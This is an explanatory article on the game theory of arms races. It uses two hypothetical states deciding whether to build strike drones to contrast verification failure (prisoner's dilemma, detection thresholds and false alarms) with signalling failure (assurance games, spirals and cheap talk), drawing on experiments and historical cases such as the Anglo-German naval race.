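# Verification failure and signalling failure as causes of arms races, and their remedies

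## What are verification failure and signalling failure?

An arms race is a competitive build-up of weapons in which each side arms mainly in response to the other. A much-studied case is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Germany began building a modern fleet in 1897, Britain built more ships to keep its lead, and both governments spent large sums on dreadnoughts, a new and heavily armed type of battleship. Slantchev's university lecture notes, *The Security Dilemma* (2005), quote the speech in which the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, defended the spending to Parliament in March 1909. Grey said that nothing would reassure Europe more than a cut in German naval spending followed by a British one, and that Britain could not drop out of the competition alone.

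Both sides in an arms race pay for weapons, and often neither ends up ahead. This can happen through either a verification failure or a signalling failure. In a verification failure, each state would exploit the other's restraint if it could get away with it, so a promise to hold back is worth little unless someone can check it. In a signalling failure, neither state would exploit the other's restraint, but neither can convince the other of this. The arms buildup would look much the same to an outsider in either case.

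### Two states and four payoffs

Norland and Estia are two hypothetical neighbouring rivals. Each has the money and the engineers to build autonomous strike drones, which pick out and attack targets without a human operator approving each strike. Each government has to decide whether to build them ("arm") or not ("restrain") without seeing the other's decision.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes this situation by giving each outcome a number, called a payoff. From the point of view of one state there are four outcomes. The usual letters for them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains, come from the words temptation, reward, punishment and sucker:

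- **T**: the state arms alone. It has drones and its rival has none.
- **R**: both restrain. Neither pays for drones or has to fear them.
- **P**: both arm. Each has paid, and each faces the other's drones.
- **S**: the state restrains alone, and its rival has drones that it cannot match.

A payoff measures how much the state values the whole outcome, combining cost, safety and bargaining power. It is not a sum of money or a count of drones. For most purposes, only the order of the four payoffs matters.

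Here are two versions of the drone decision. In each cell Norland's payoff comes first and Estia's second.

**Matrix A: a prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0)**

| | Estia restrains | Estia arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Norland restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Norland arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Matrix B: an assurance game (R = 5, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0)**

| | Estia restrains | Estia arms |
|---|---|---|
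| **Norland restrains** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Norland arms** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two matrices differ only in the order of a state's top two preferences. In Matrix A, a state most wants to be the only one with drones, while in Matrix B it most wants nobody to have them.

W. W. Norton's textbook supplement *A Primer on Game Theory* defines three terms that are enough to work out what happens. A *best response* is a state's best choice given what it expects the other state to do. A *dominant strategy* is a state's best choice whatever the other does. An *equilibrium* is an outcome in which both states play best responses, so neither can gain by changing only its own choice.

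Start with Norland in Matrix A. If Estia restrains, Norland gets 5 by arming and 3 by restraining. If Estia arms, Norland gets 1 by arming and 0 by restraining. Arming wins both times, so it is Norland's dominant strategy, and since the table is symmetric it is Estia's too. The only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where each gets 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had from mutual restraint. (Taking turns at being the armed one would not beat restraint either: each would average 2.5.)

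Norland reached this result using only its own payoffs, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, are all each player needs to know for the argument to work. Better intelligence about Estia's state of mind would therefore not change Norland's decision.

The prisoner's dilemma came out of military research at the RAND Corporation. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, held separately, who each do better by confessing regardless of what the other does.

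In Matrix B, by contrast, Norland has no dominant strategy; its best response is to do whatever it expects Estia to do. If Estia restrains, Norland gets 5 by restraining and 3 by arming. If Estia arms, Norland gets 0 by restraining and 1 by arming. The game has two equilibria, one in which both states restrain and get 5 each, and one in which both arm and get 1 each. Once both are arming, neither can switch to restraint on its own without dropping to 0.

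Assurance games are also called stag hunts, after a story of Rousseau's. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but each is tempted to leave and catch a rabbit for fear that the other will do so first. W. W. Norton gives a military version. Two states keep troops at their common border, where an accident could start a war. If neither wants to attack, each would rather have both sides withdraw than have both stay, or even than be the only one with troops in place. But neither wants to be the only one to withdraw. Each will withdraw if it trusts the other, meaning only that it expects the other to cooperate.

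Which set of payoffs a state has depends most clearly on whether it is expansionist or a security seeker. An expansionist state would use a military advantage to take something from others, while a security seeker arms only from fear and would stop if it felt safe. For an expansionist Estia, a monopoly on strike drones is a chance to win territory or concessions, which pushes T above R. A security-seeking Estia would gain little from a monopoly, which would cost money and frighten its neighbour. However, a state that does not want anyone's land might still highly value the extra safety of being the only one with the drones, and its payoffs would then have the order of Matrix A.

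### What a state has done and what it wants

Suppose Norland and Estia have the payoffs of Matrix A and sign a treaty banning strike drones. The treaty doesn't change the payoffs. Each state still gets 5 if it builds in secret while the other complies, but only 3 if it complies too. The threat of a response might hold the treaty together, since Norland could start building its own drones or impose some penalty if it caught Estia cheating. (This needs a second round of play, which a one-shot matrix leaves out.) The threat can deter Estia only if Norland would detect the cheating before Estia could exploit its advantage.

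So the treaty depends on verification, which means checking whether a state has done what it agreed to do. A **verification failure** occurs when restraint breaks down because a state would gain from cheating and the other side could not detect it well enough or soon enough. If a state would not gain from cheating, poor detection alone gives it no reason to cheat.

Matrix B needs an addition before it can explain signalling failure, because it assumes that each state knows the other's payoffs. Two governments that both knew they were in Matrix B could still get stuck in the bad equilibrium, but they could easily negotiate a way out, since both would gain from mutual restraint and neither would have a reason to break the agreement. Real governments know their own payoffs, roughly, but have to guess the other side's.

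If Norland has the payoffs of Matrix B and Estia has those of Matrix A, Estia arms whatever Norland does. Norland foresees this and arms too, since that gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mixed game of this kind, in which only one player has a dominant reason to defect, but both defect because the other player can predict that defection.

If Estia is instead a security seeker with the payoffs of Matrix B, but Norland believes it is expansionist, Norland reasons exactly as before and arms. Estia sees the drones and arms in turn, which Norland takes as proof that it was right. Estia could truthfully announce that it has no hostile aims, but an expansionist Estia would announce the same thing. This is a **signalling failure**, in which arming continues because a state with defensive aims cannot convince others that its aims are defensive.

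Verification concerns what a state has done, and signalling concerns what it wants. An inspector who walks through Estia's hangars can report how many drones they hold, but not what the Estian cabinet would do with them. Similarly, Norland might know that Estia would like to be the only one with drones, yet not know whether a factory in the mountains is making them.

The distinction between the two failures is not sharp. Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that inspection can calm two states that would each show restraint if the other did, though even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the other side will not turn aggressive later. Finding no drones in Estia's hangars is some evidence of its present intentions and gives the inspecting state more time, but that state may still fear what Estia will want in five years.

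### The security dilemma and its several meanings

The idea behind signalling failure predates the game theory. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), the political scientist John Herz wrote that wherever groups live side by side with no higher authority over them, each fears attack and gathers power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst. Herz called the result a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation". In its now standard sense, a security dilemma is a situation in which a state's steps to protect itself make other states less safe and lead them to respond.

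The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea at about the same time and called it the "irreducible dilemma". *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) contrasts the two men's explanations. Herz emphasised structure, arguing that fear sets groups against each other because there is no authority above them. Butterfield emphasised a failure of understanding, since people who know their own intentions are peaceful find it hard to see how anyone could consider them a threat. In Butterfield's view, Norland's ministers sincerely regard their drones as defensive and Estia's complaints as a pretext.

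Terminology varies between texts. Booth and Wheeler use "security dilemma" only for the predicament of a decision-maker who must first interpret the other side's weapons and then choose between deterrence and reassurance. They use "security paradox" for the spiral that follows when two peaceful states choose badly. They also hold that a government that has decided its rival is a definite threat no longer faces a security dilemma, only a strategic challenge.

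A more troublesome habit is to treat the security dilemma as a case of the prisoner's dilemma. The textbook chapter *Game Theory or the Theory of Interdependent Decisions* approvingly quotes the view that a prisoner's dilemma can illuminate it, and Slantchev applies the comparison to the Anglo-German race with a numerical example. Peace at the outset is worth $10 billion to each country. A fleet costs $3 billion, and a country with the only new fleet can extract $5 billion of concessions from the other. In billions of dollars, a country therefore gets 10 − 3 + 5 = 12 if it alone builds, 10 if neither builds, 7 if both build, and 5 if only the other builds. These payoffs have the same order as those in Matrix A, so both countries build.

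The arithmetic is right, but it fits poorly with the preceding account of the spiral, in which Slantchev stresses that neither state need be bent on expansion. The prospect of gaining $5 billion makes building attractive when the other country shows restraint. If each country still feared losing $5 billion but would gain nothing from taking it, building alone would yield only 10 − 3 = 7, less than the 10 from mutual restraint. Each country's best response to restraint would then be restraint, and the naval race would become an assurance game even though the ships cost the same.

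So the name a text uses is a poor guide to the mechanism it describes, and the payoffs are a better one. The danger is cheating if a state gains by arming while its rival holds back (T > R), and mistrust if it does better by holding back too (R > T). Which order fits actual arms races is disputed, and *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of the problem.

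### The remedies on offer

Proposals for stopping or preventing arms races fall roughly into four groups. *Payoff restructuring* changes the gains and losses from arming and restraint so that restraint becomes the better choice. Its methods include penalties for violators, rewards for compliance, and collective security, in which a coalition treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. *Inspection* lets each side check what the other has built, through visits, sensors or exchanged records. *Costly signals* are acts that a state with hostile aims would find too expensive or risky to imitate, such as giving up a weapon that an attacker would need. *Structural limits* restrict the type, number, location or design of weapons to remove an ability to attack. Examples are a cap on the range of Norland's and Estia's drones, and a strip along the border from which both sides withdraw their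 forces, like the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea.

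## Why does restraint collapse when compliance cannot be checked?

Even perfect inspection would not stop Norland and Estia from arming if they face the drone decision of Matrix A only once. Arming is the dominant strategy there, so Norland would arm whatever a spy in the Estian cabinet reported, and an equally well-informed Estia would do the same.

Checking helps only if detected cheating can have consequences. An outside power might penalise the cheater, which changes the payoffs. Otherwise the two states have to respond themselves, because no authority stands above states, which also means they cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises (Oye 1985, *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*). If they face the same decision repeatedly, each can answer the other's cheating this year with its own drones next year. The political scientist James Fearon notes that this repeated prisoner's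 dilemma became a common model of arms races, in which cooperative equilibria represent possible arms control agreements.

### How much detection is enough

Suppose Norland and Estia play Matrix A every year and have agreed to restrain. If one of them cheats, the other finds out at the end of the year with probability *q*. Once that happens the agreement is over for good, and both arm every year from then on. Each government values a payoff one year away at δ times the same payoff today, where δ lies between 0 and 1. A low δ can mean impatience, or doubt that the relationship will last. (Neither state may know which year is the last. In a known final year both would arm, which removes the reason to restrain in the year before it, and so on back to the start.)

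Now let Estia consider cheating for one year. It gains T − R immediately. If Norland catches it, Estia loses R − P in every later year, and since δ + δ² + δ³ + … adds up to δ/(1 − δ), that loss is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Estia suffers it with probability *q*. It therefore complies if

T − R ≤ *q* × δ(R − P)/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

***q* ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P)).**

The threshold is the same for a plan to cheat every year until caught, because a state that cheats undetected one year faces the same choice the next.

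In Matrix A, T − R and R − P are both 2, so they cancel and the threshold is (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.8 that is 0.2/0.8, so a 25% chance of detection each year is enough to stop Estia from cheating. At δ = 0.6 the chance has to be at least 67%, and at δ = 0.5 detection has to be certain. Below 0.5 the threshold is greater than 1, so two governments that care so little about the future will break the agreement even if each can see everything the other does.

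Patience and detection can thus partly substitute for each other. Game theorists have studied this trade-off in settings far more general than Matrix A. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a bound on the strength of players' incentives, based on how much they discount the future, how precise the monitoring is and how much their payoffs vary while they cooperate.

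### Slow detection and short leads

Detection that is certain but slow may not deter cheating. Suppose Estia's rival always discovers its secret drones, but only after *k* years. By cheating, Estia gains T − R in each of those years and loses R − P in every later year, so it complies only if δᵏ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.5 in Matrix A. At δ = 0.8, Estia complies if discovery takes three years (0.8³ = 0.51) but cheats if it takes four (0.8⁴ = 0.41). At δ = 0.6, it cheats even if discovery takes only two years.

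These results depend on how long a round lasts. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, which draws its examples from nineteenth- and twentieth-century arms races that did not end in war, link the length of a round to how fast a state can see and respond to a rival's move. If it can respond within a week, they write, the right model is a game played weekly. No annual inspection can deter a government with a δ of 0.4 per year from cheating. But if the other side can inspect and respond monthly, the relevant δ is the twelfth root of 0.4, about 0.93, and an 8% chance of detection each month is enough. The response has to be as quick as the inspection, so a monthly inspection does little for a state that needs three years to build its own drones. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, likewise observes that tit-for-tat, the strategy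 of copying the other side's last move, is stable only if retaliation is prompt.

A weapon that is very useful even for a short time also raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. Suppose that whichever state had drones alone could seize a disputed province, so that T rises to 7 and S falls to −2. The gain from cheating doubles to 4, and the required chance of detection doubles to 0.5 at δ = 0.8. At δ = 0.6, even certain detection is not enough. Cheating is harder still to deter if the head start lasts. If Estia would still be ahead after being caught, and so get 2 a year instead of 1, it would lose only 1 a year, and at δ = 0.8 only certain detection would deter it. If the lead would leave it with 3 or more a year, it would lose nothing by being caught.

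S affects how Norland behaves while it is unsure. It does not appear in the formula because Estia's temptation does not depend on how much Norland would suffer. Jervis argues that a state which could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign of danger. He thinks the best situation is one in which a state would lose little from being exploited but would suffer heavily in the long run if cooperation broke down. The two sides in the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb disagreed about how much the United States would lose by falling behind. Opponents thought it could tolerate a temporary Soviet lead, and supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

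### False alarms

In the model so far, Norland sometimes misses cheating but never accuses an innocent Estia. Downs and colleagues list four sources of uncertainty in arms races: strategic misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. Several of these can produce false accusations as well as missed violations. Estia might hide a factory. Norland's analysts might mistake a warehouse for one, or take a crop-spraying drone for a weapon. An Estian general might build a prototype drone without telling the cabinet, and Norland would then be right about the drone but wrong to think the government had approved it. Downs and colleagues add that some patterns of preferences that would not lead to an arms race under perfect information can lead to one without it.

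Let *f* be the probability that the agreement collapses in a year when both states have complied, and let *q* now be the probability that it collapses in a year when one has cheated. False alarms weaken deterrence in two ways. Estia may suffer the punishment even if it behaves, so complying protects it less. And the agreement is worth less to Estia in the first place, because an accident will probably end it before long. The condition becomes

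*q* ≥ *f* + (T − R)(1 − δ + δ*f*) / (δ(R − P)),

which for Matrix A reduces to (1 − δ)/δ + 2*f*. Each percentage point of false alarms therefore has to be made up with two points of detection.

**Chance of detection needed to sustain restraint in Matrix A**

| Weight on next year (δ) | No false alarms | 5% false alarms a year | 10% false alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
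| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | impossible | impossible |

Even an agreement that clears the threshold may not last. With false alarms in 5% of years, it is more likely than not to collapse within 14 years even if nobody cheats. Norland could lower *f* by making its inspectors slower to accuse, but this would tend to lower *q* too, because they would miss more real cheating.

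Much of the damage comes from the rule that one accusation ends cooperation for good, which game theorists call a *grim trigger*. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) calculates this damage for a game with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 in which each player misreads the other's move 10% of the time. Even while both cooperate, at least one player mistakenly sees a defection in 19% of rounds. On a scale where permanent mutual defection is worth 0 and permanent cooperation is worth 1, two players using the grim trigger can expect only 0.369.

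Tit-for-tat punishes for only one round at a time, but mistakes disrupt it too. Suppose both states use it and Norland wrongly concludes that Estia armed this year. Next year Norland arms while Estia, which has seen nothing wrong, restrains. The year after, Estia arms in reply, and Norland returns to restraint because Estia restrained the year before. They keep alternating, each averaging 2.5 instead of 3 and each thinking of its own drones as retaliation. Another mistake at the wrong moment can leave both arming every year.

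Reacting more slowly makes a state less likely to retaliate by mistake, but it also lets the other side cheat. Under *tit-for-two-tats*, a state arms only after the other has appeared to arm twice in a row. If Norland misjudges Estia in 5% of years and its errors are independent, the chance that it will be wrong in both of any two given years is 1 in 400. This probably understates the risk, since analysts who mistake a warehouse for a factory one year may well do so again the next. If Estia knows that Norland will overlook a single violation, it can cheat every other year, earning 5 when it cheats and 3 when it doesn't, for an average of 4.

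*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of mildness. A *lenient* strategy does not punish the first apparent violation, and a *forgiving* one returns to cooperation after punishing. The paper also describes a case in which noise helps protect a lenient strategy from exploitation. A player who cooperates until two bad rounds in a row and then defects forever is easy to exploit if nobody makes mistakes, because the first violation goes unpunished. When mistakes happen, an opponent who takes advantage of this risks an accident in the next round that ends cooperation permanently. In the most generous of the paper's games, two players using this strategy were in equilibrium if the error rate was between about 3% and 28%.

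### How people play with errors

Fudenberg and colleagues tested this on 384 volunteers at a Harvard laboratory. Pairs of anonymous players repeated a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, which corresponds to δ, so games lasted about eight rounds. In the main sessions a computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. Players learned when this had happened to their own move, but could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. This resembles the unauthorised Estian prototype, where the violation is real but the government did not order it.

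Players cooperated in 32% of rounds when cooperating gave the partner only 3 points, and in 49%, 61% and 59% of rounds when it gave 4, 5 and 8 points. The low figure fits the theory, since with errors at that rate the only equilibrium of the 3-point game is for both players to always defect. The errors rule out cooperation in equilibrium. In the same game without errors, the formula above gives a detection threshold of 0.29, and players who see every move correctly are far above it.

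The researchers also ran the 8-point game with fewer errors and with none. In the table, leniency is how often a player kept cooperating right after the partner's first defection, and forgiveness is how often a player who had begun to punish went back to cooperating.

| Chance that a move is reversed | Rounds with cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
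| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

A few errors did not measurably reduce cooperation, and players became much more tolerant once they knew that accidents were possible. Many wrote afterwards that they had attributed a first defection to error. At an error rate of 1/8, players were still tolerant, but cooperation fell.

Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies the players were using and simulated how well each would do against that mix. In the 8-point game with the high error rate, tit-for-two-tats scored 29.7, ordinary tit-for-tat 29.0, the grim trigger 24.0 and constant defection 21.0. Waiting for a second offence before retaliating was therefore only slightly better than tit-for-tat, while never forgiving was much worse. In the 3-point game, where cooperation could not be sustained, constant defection scored best. The advice to forgive therefore applies only when restraint is worth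 enough to both sides.

Some players said they cooperated at first and then defected, hoping their partner would blame the computer's noise. An estimated 23% of players in the 8-point game always defected, although this was the worst of the common strategies. The researchers suggest that these players hardly ever tried cooperating and so did not learn that it would have earned them more.

In 2016, Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment from *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. FORRT's entry on the paper, in an online atlas of replications, records the attempt as successful.

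### Noisy observation

Aoyagi and colleagues tested errors in observing moves rather than in making them, which is closer to misreading a satellite photograph. Their 206 subjects in New York played a prisoner's dilemma that continued with probability 0.9 after each round. One group saw their partners' moves perfectly. For the other two groups, each report of a move was wrong 10% of the time. Under "public" monitoring, both players saw both reports, as two states would if they shared an inspector's findings. Under "private" monitoring, each player saw only the report on the other player, as when two intelligence services keep their conclusions to themselves. The expected payoffs were the same for all three groups.

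Cooperation should be hardest under private monitoring, because a player who sees a bad report does not know whether the partner suspects a problem. In theory, players can then sustain cooperation only with complicated strategies that involve some randomness. In the last four games of each session, players cooperated in 46% of rounds under perfect monitoring, 58% under public monitoring and 46% under private monitoring. Noise did not reduce cooperation. Cooperation was significantly higher under public monitoring than under perfect monitoring, but the difference between public and private monitoring was not statistically significant.

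Players adapted, as they did in the Harvard experiment. The estimated share of lenient strategies was 33% under perfect monitoring, 48% under public monitoring and 51% under private monitoring. In the published version of the paper, Aoyagi and colleagues (2019) conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the effect of noise on efficiency.

This experiment does not show that poor verification is harmless, because it did not test how people behave when cheating usually goes unseen, as it might with a factory inside a mountain. With the experiment's payoffs and no false alarms, the formula requires a detection chance of only about 4%. Allowing for false alarms raises the figure to about 30% for players who use the grim trigger. A player who cheated had a 91% chance of producing at least one bad report, so the subjects had more than enough detection, but they also had too many alarms.

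### From students to states

These experiments are good evidence about the logic of the problem. They show that people cooperate more when the payoffs make cooperation sustainable, and that many work out for themselves that they should overlook an isolated offence when accidents are common. Officials with months to think should be able to grasp this too, since students did so while taking an average of 1.3 seconds per decision in the Harvard experiment.

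The numbers do not transfer to states. The Harvard players earned about $22 each, including a $10 fee for turning up, and lost 2 points, or about seven cents at 30 points to the dollar, when they were exploited for a round. If Jervis is right that vulnerability makes states quick to react, a government that could lose a war by waiting for a second violation will be less lenient than these players were. The players also knew the payoffs and the exact error rate, whereas a government has to estimate both and may disagree with its own intelligence service about the error rate. After each game, the players started afresh with a new partner and could learn from their mistakes, but Norland always faces Estia and remembers what happened last time.

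Firms that fix prices illegally are a useful intermediate case, since they too have a lot to gain from cheating and no court to enforce their agreement. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research by Harrington and Skrzypacz on cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins. The members of those cartels went to great lengths to let one another see their sales, and sold to one another to transfer profits and keep the agreement going, rather than relying on tolerance alone.

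## Why do states that want only safety arm against each other?

In Matrix B, Norland would rather restrain than arm if Estia restrains too, but it has to choose before it knows what Estia will do. Its choice depends on how likely it thinks Estia is to restrain, and on how bad it would be to restrain while Estia arms.

### How much trust restraint needs

Let *p* be the probability, in Norland's estimate, that Estia will restrain. If Norland restrains, it gets R with probability *p* and S otherwise. If it arms, it gets T with probability *p* and P otherwise. It therefore does at least as well by restraining if

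*p*R + (1 − *p*)S ≥ *p*T + (1 − *p*)P,

which rearranges to

***p* ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).**

P − S is what a state loses by trusting wrongly, and R − T is what it loses by arming needlessly. In Matrix B these are 1 and 2, so the threshold is 1/3, and Norland should restrain itself even if it thinks Estia is somewhat more likely to arm than not. If being caught unarmed would be a disaster, so that S = −5, the loss from trusting wrongly rises to 6 and the threshold to 3/4. In Matrix A, where arming is dominant, Norland does better by arming however much it trusts Estia.

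S did not appear in the formula for deterring cheating, but it matters a great deal here. Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. He writes that a hunter who will starve if he misses today's meal goes after the rabbit, even if he trusts his companions and prefers venison. He also contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with a stable government, could wait until a troublemaker on the Continent had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and would have been in grave danger by then, so it reacted to every disturbance and claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs.

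Norland's estimate of *p* combines two doubts. Estia may be expansionist, in which case it will arm anyway, or it may be a security seeker that arms because it does not trust Norland. With S = −5, and a security-seeking Estia certain to restrain, Norland can tolerate a 25% chance that Estia is expansionist. If a security-seeking Estia would restrain only 80% of the time, that tolerance falls to about 6%, since 0.94 × 0.8 is roughly 0.75.

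### How a spiral starts

Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define a spiral as a conflict in which each side's hostile behaviour provokes more from the other. Scholars have blamed fear and misperception for many wars, including the First World War, the Korean War and the Iraq War, according to *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025).

Suppose Norland and Estia are both security seekers with S = −5, so that each needs 75% trust. Each initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is expansionist and assumes that a security seeker would restrain, which puts trust at 90%. Then Norland buys a fleet of transport aircraft for earthquake relief, but the aircraft could also carry troops over the border.

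Estia's analysts estimate an 80% chance that an expansionist Norland would have bought such aircraft, and a 20% chance that a security-seeking one would have. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that Norland is expansionist is now 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. Trust has fallen to 69%, so Estia starts building drones.

Norland's ministers know that their aircraft threaten nobody and assume that Estia knows it too, so they see no innocent reason for Estia's drones. If they initially put the chance that Estia is expansionist at 10%, and think an expansionist Estia would be 90% likely to build the drones and a security-seeking one only 10% likely, their estimate rises to 50%. Norland then arms, and Estia takes this as confirmation that the aircraft were a threat.

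The second inference was wrong because Norland did not account for the effect of its own purchase. If its ministers had realised that a frightened but peaceful Estia might well respond with drones, say with 60% probability, their estimate would have risen only to 14%. They would then have had good reason to explain the aircraft before building anything.

Governments do make the mistake of assuming that other states know they are peaceful. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear it. Acheson said that a state that objected should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) cites a 1999 newsletter on South Asia, which reported that people in India often said Pakistan understood that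 India had no hostile designs on it. The newsletter also reported a strong sense in Pakistan that a major Indian attack could threaten the nation's survival.

Empathizing with a rival also has risks. British leaders in the 1930s were so aware of how the First World War might have started by mistake that they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis thinks their policy would have suited a Germany content with its borders, but instead it helped to destroy Europe. States can also enter a spiral knowingly. In the kind that the MIT notes trace to the security dilemma, a state knows that its measures threaten others and will probably provoke them, but sees no other way to make itself safe.

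### Does suspicion need a mistake?

Estia's first inference was unbiased, because Estia considered which kind of neighbour would be more likely to buy the aircraft and adjusted its opinion accordingly. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) examined when such rational updating produces a spiral. In his model, states are either expansionist or security seekers, and each gathers some fallible intelligence about the other, which leaves some states trusting and others fearful. Norland thus has to guess both what Estia wants and how frightened Estia is. The states first decide whether to build arms and may later attack, with an advantage for whichever strikes first. Unlike in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation does not depend on the threat of future punishment.

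In one outcome of this model, expansionist states and fearful security seekers build arms, while trusting security seekers do not. Suppose again that the chance of a state being expansionist is 10%, and that half of all security seekers are fearful. A neighbour that sees a build-up should raise its estimate to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.45), or 18%. If it sees no build-up, it should lower its estimate to zero. If all security seekers were fearful and built, a build-up would reveal nothing and the estimate would stay at 10%. A build-up should therefore alarm a rational observer more when a peaceful state is more likely to have gone without one.

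Kydd used the same logic to question whether security seekers must spiral into an arms race. If building arms raises suspicion, refraining can lower it, and a security seeker may accept the risk of holding back to show its aims. He found this especially likely for weak states and for states to which arms races and wars are very costly. His later work on reassurance develops the idea of costly signals. Baliga and Sjöström infer from his model that security seekers have no reason to arm at all if expansionist states are rare enough.

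### How a small doubt can spread

Baliga and Sjöström's model gives a much bleaker answer. Kydd's states are either expansionist or not, whereas governments in this model vary continuously in how much they dislike arming. One leader enjoys the prestige of a new weapon, while another would rather spend the money on the poor. Each government knows only its own attitude to arming.

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0 to both Norland and Estia. A state loses 10 if only the other has drones. If it alone has drones, it gains 0.4 minus the cost of building them, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 8. A government whose cost is below 0.4 arms whatever the other does, and each government has a 5% chance of being this kind. All the others would prefer mutual restraint.

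Each government now has its own trust threshold. If drones would cost it 4, it needs 62.5% trust in the other side before it holds back; at a cost of 8, it needs 21%. A government with a cost of 0.5 needs 99%, but nobody can have more than 95% trust when 5% of governments always arm. Every government with a cost of up to 0.88 therefore arms as well, which raises the share that arm from 5% to 11%. Trust can now be at most 89%, so the next group arms too. The share keeps rising in this way to 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%.

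Both governments are certain to arm, even though there is a 90% chance that both would prefer mutual restraint. They arm solely because of what each infers the other must be thinking, without either having bought an ambiguous aircraft or misread a satellite photograph.

Arming is certain only if what Baliga and Sjöström call the *multiplier condition* holds. For every cost *c*, the share of governments with a cost below *c* must be at least *c* divided by the loss from being caught unarmed. The example meets this condition because *c*/8 is always greater than *c*/10. The condition would fail if 5% of governments had costs below 0.4 and the rest had costs between 5 and 8. None of the rest would then be close enough to arming for fear of the 5% to tip the decision, so arming would not spread. It does not spread in Kydd's model for the same reason, since the types of government there are separate.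 The chain also cannot start if everyone knows the cost of one of the two governments.

So the result depends on governments being very unsure how strongly the other side dislikes arming, which seems plausible for secretive rivals. It also assumes that governments follow the chain of reasoning to its end. If they stopped after the first three steps, 27% would arm and the rest would not. The example does show that a high probability of peaceful intentions on both sides does not guarantee a peaceful result.

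### What talk can do

Norland could tell Estia that it does not intend to arm. Game theorists call a statement that requires no sacrifice and binds nobody *cheap talk*. Estia can easily dismiss it, since each government wants the other to show restraint and so has a motive to sound peaceful.

Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can help all the same, because governments also want to avoid a mismatch. In their solution the governments first announce, at the same time, that they are doves or hawks, and they fall into three groups:

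- **Normal** governments, with high costs of arming, say they are doves and mean it.
- **Very tough** governments, with the lowest costs, also say they are doves, but arm.
- **Fairly tough** governments, which come in between, say they are hawks. They mainly want to do whatever the other side does, and an honest answer settles the matter.

If both governments say they are hawks, both restrain, since each knows that the other would rather match its choice than arm regardless. If one says hawk and the other dove, both arm. If both say they are doves, the normal ones restrain and the very tough ones arm. The contagion stops because the fairly tough governments announce that they are hawks. This removes many of the governments that were close to arming from the self-declared doves, so the contagion can no longer spread through them to the normal ones.

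Under Baliga and Sjöström's equations, 64% of governments in the example above are normal, 17% are fairly tough and 19% are very tough. The table shows the outcomes for this mix and for a world in which only 0.5% of governments would always arm.

| | Both restrain | Only one arms | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Talk, 5% always arm | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| Talk, 0.5% always arm | 73% | 19% | 9% |

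Talk makes every type of government better off on average, and the chance of mutual restraint approaches certainty as governments that always arm become extremely rare. But talk also exposes normal governments to exploitation. Baliga and Sjöström show that it can prevent arms races only if the most hostile governments sometimes get away with arming alone. Their historical example is the naval accord of 1935. Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one, but later abandoned the accord. Britain had been just as sincere in 1912, when Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year, but that time the Germans openly took a hard line and the race continued.

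The same model has other possible outcomes, including one in which both sides ignore everything they hear. In practice, talk can also backfire. In 1907 the German emperor told a reporter that his navy was meant for use against Japan. Kydd calls the claim preposterous, and it only made relations with Britain worse.

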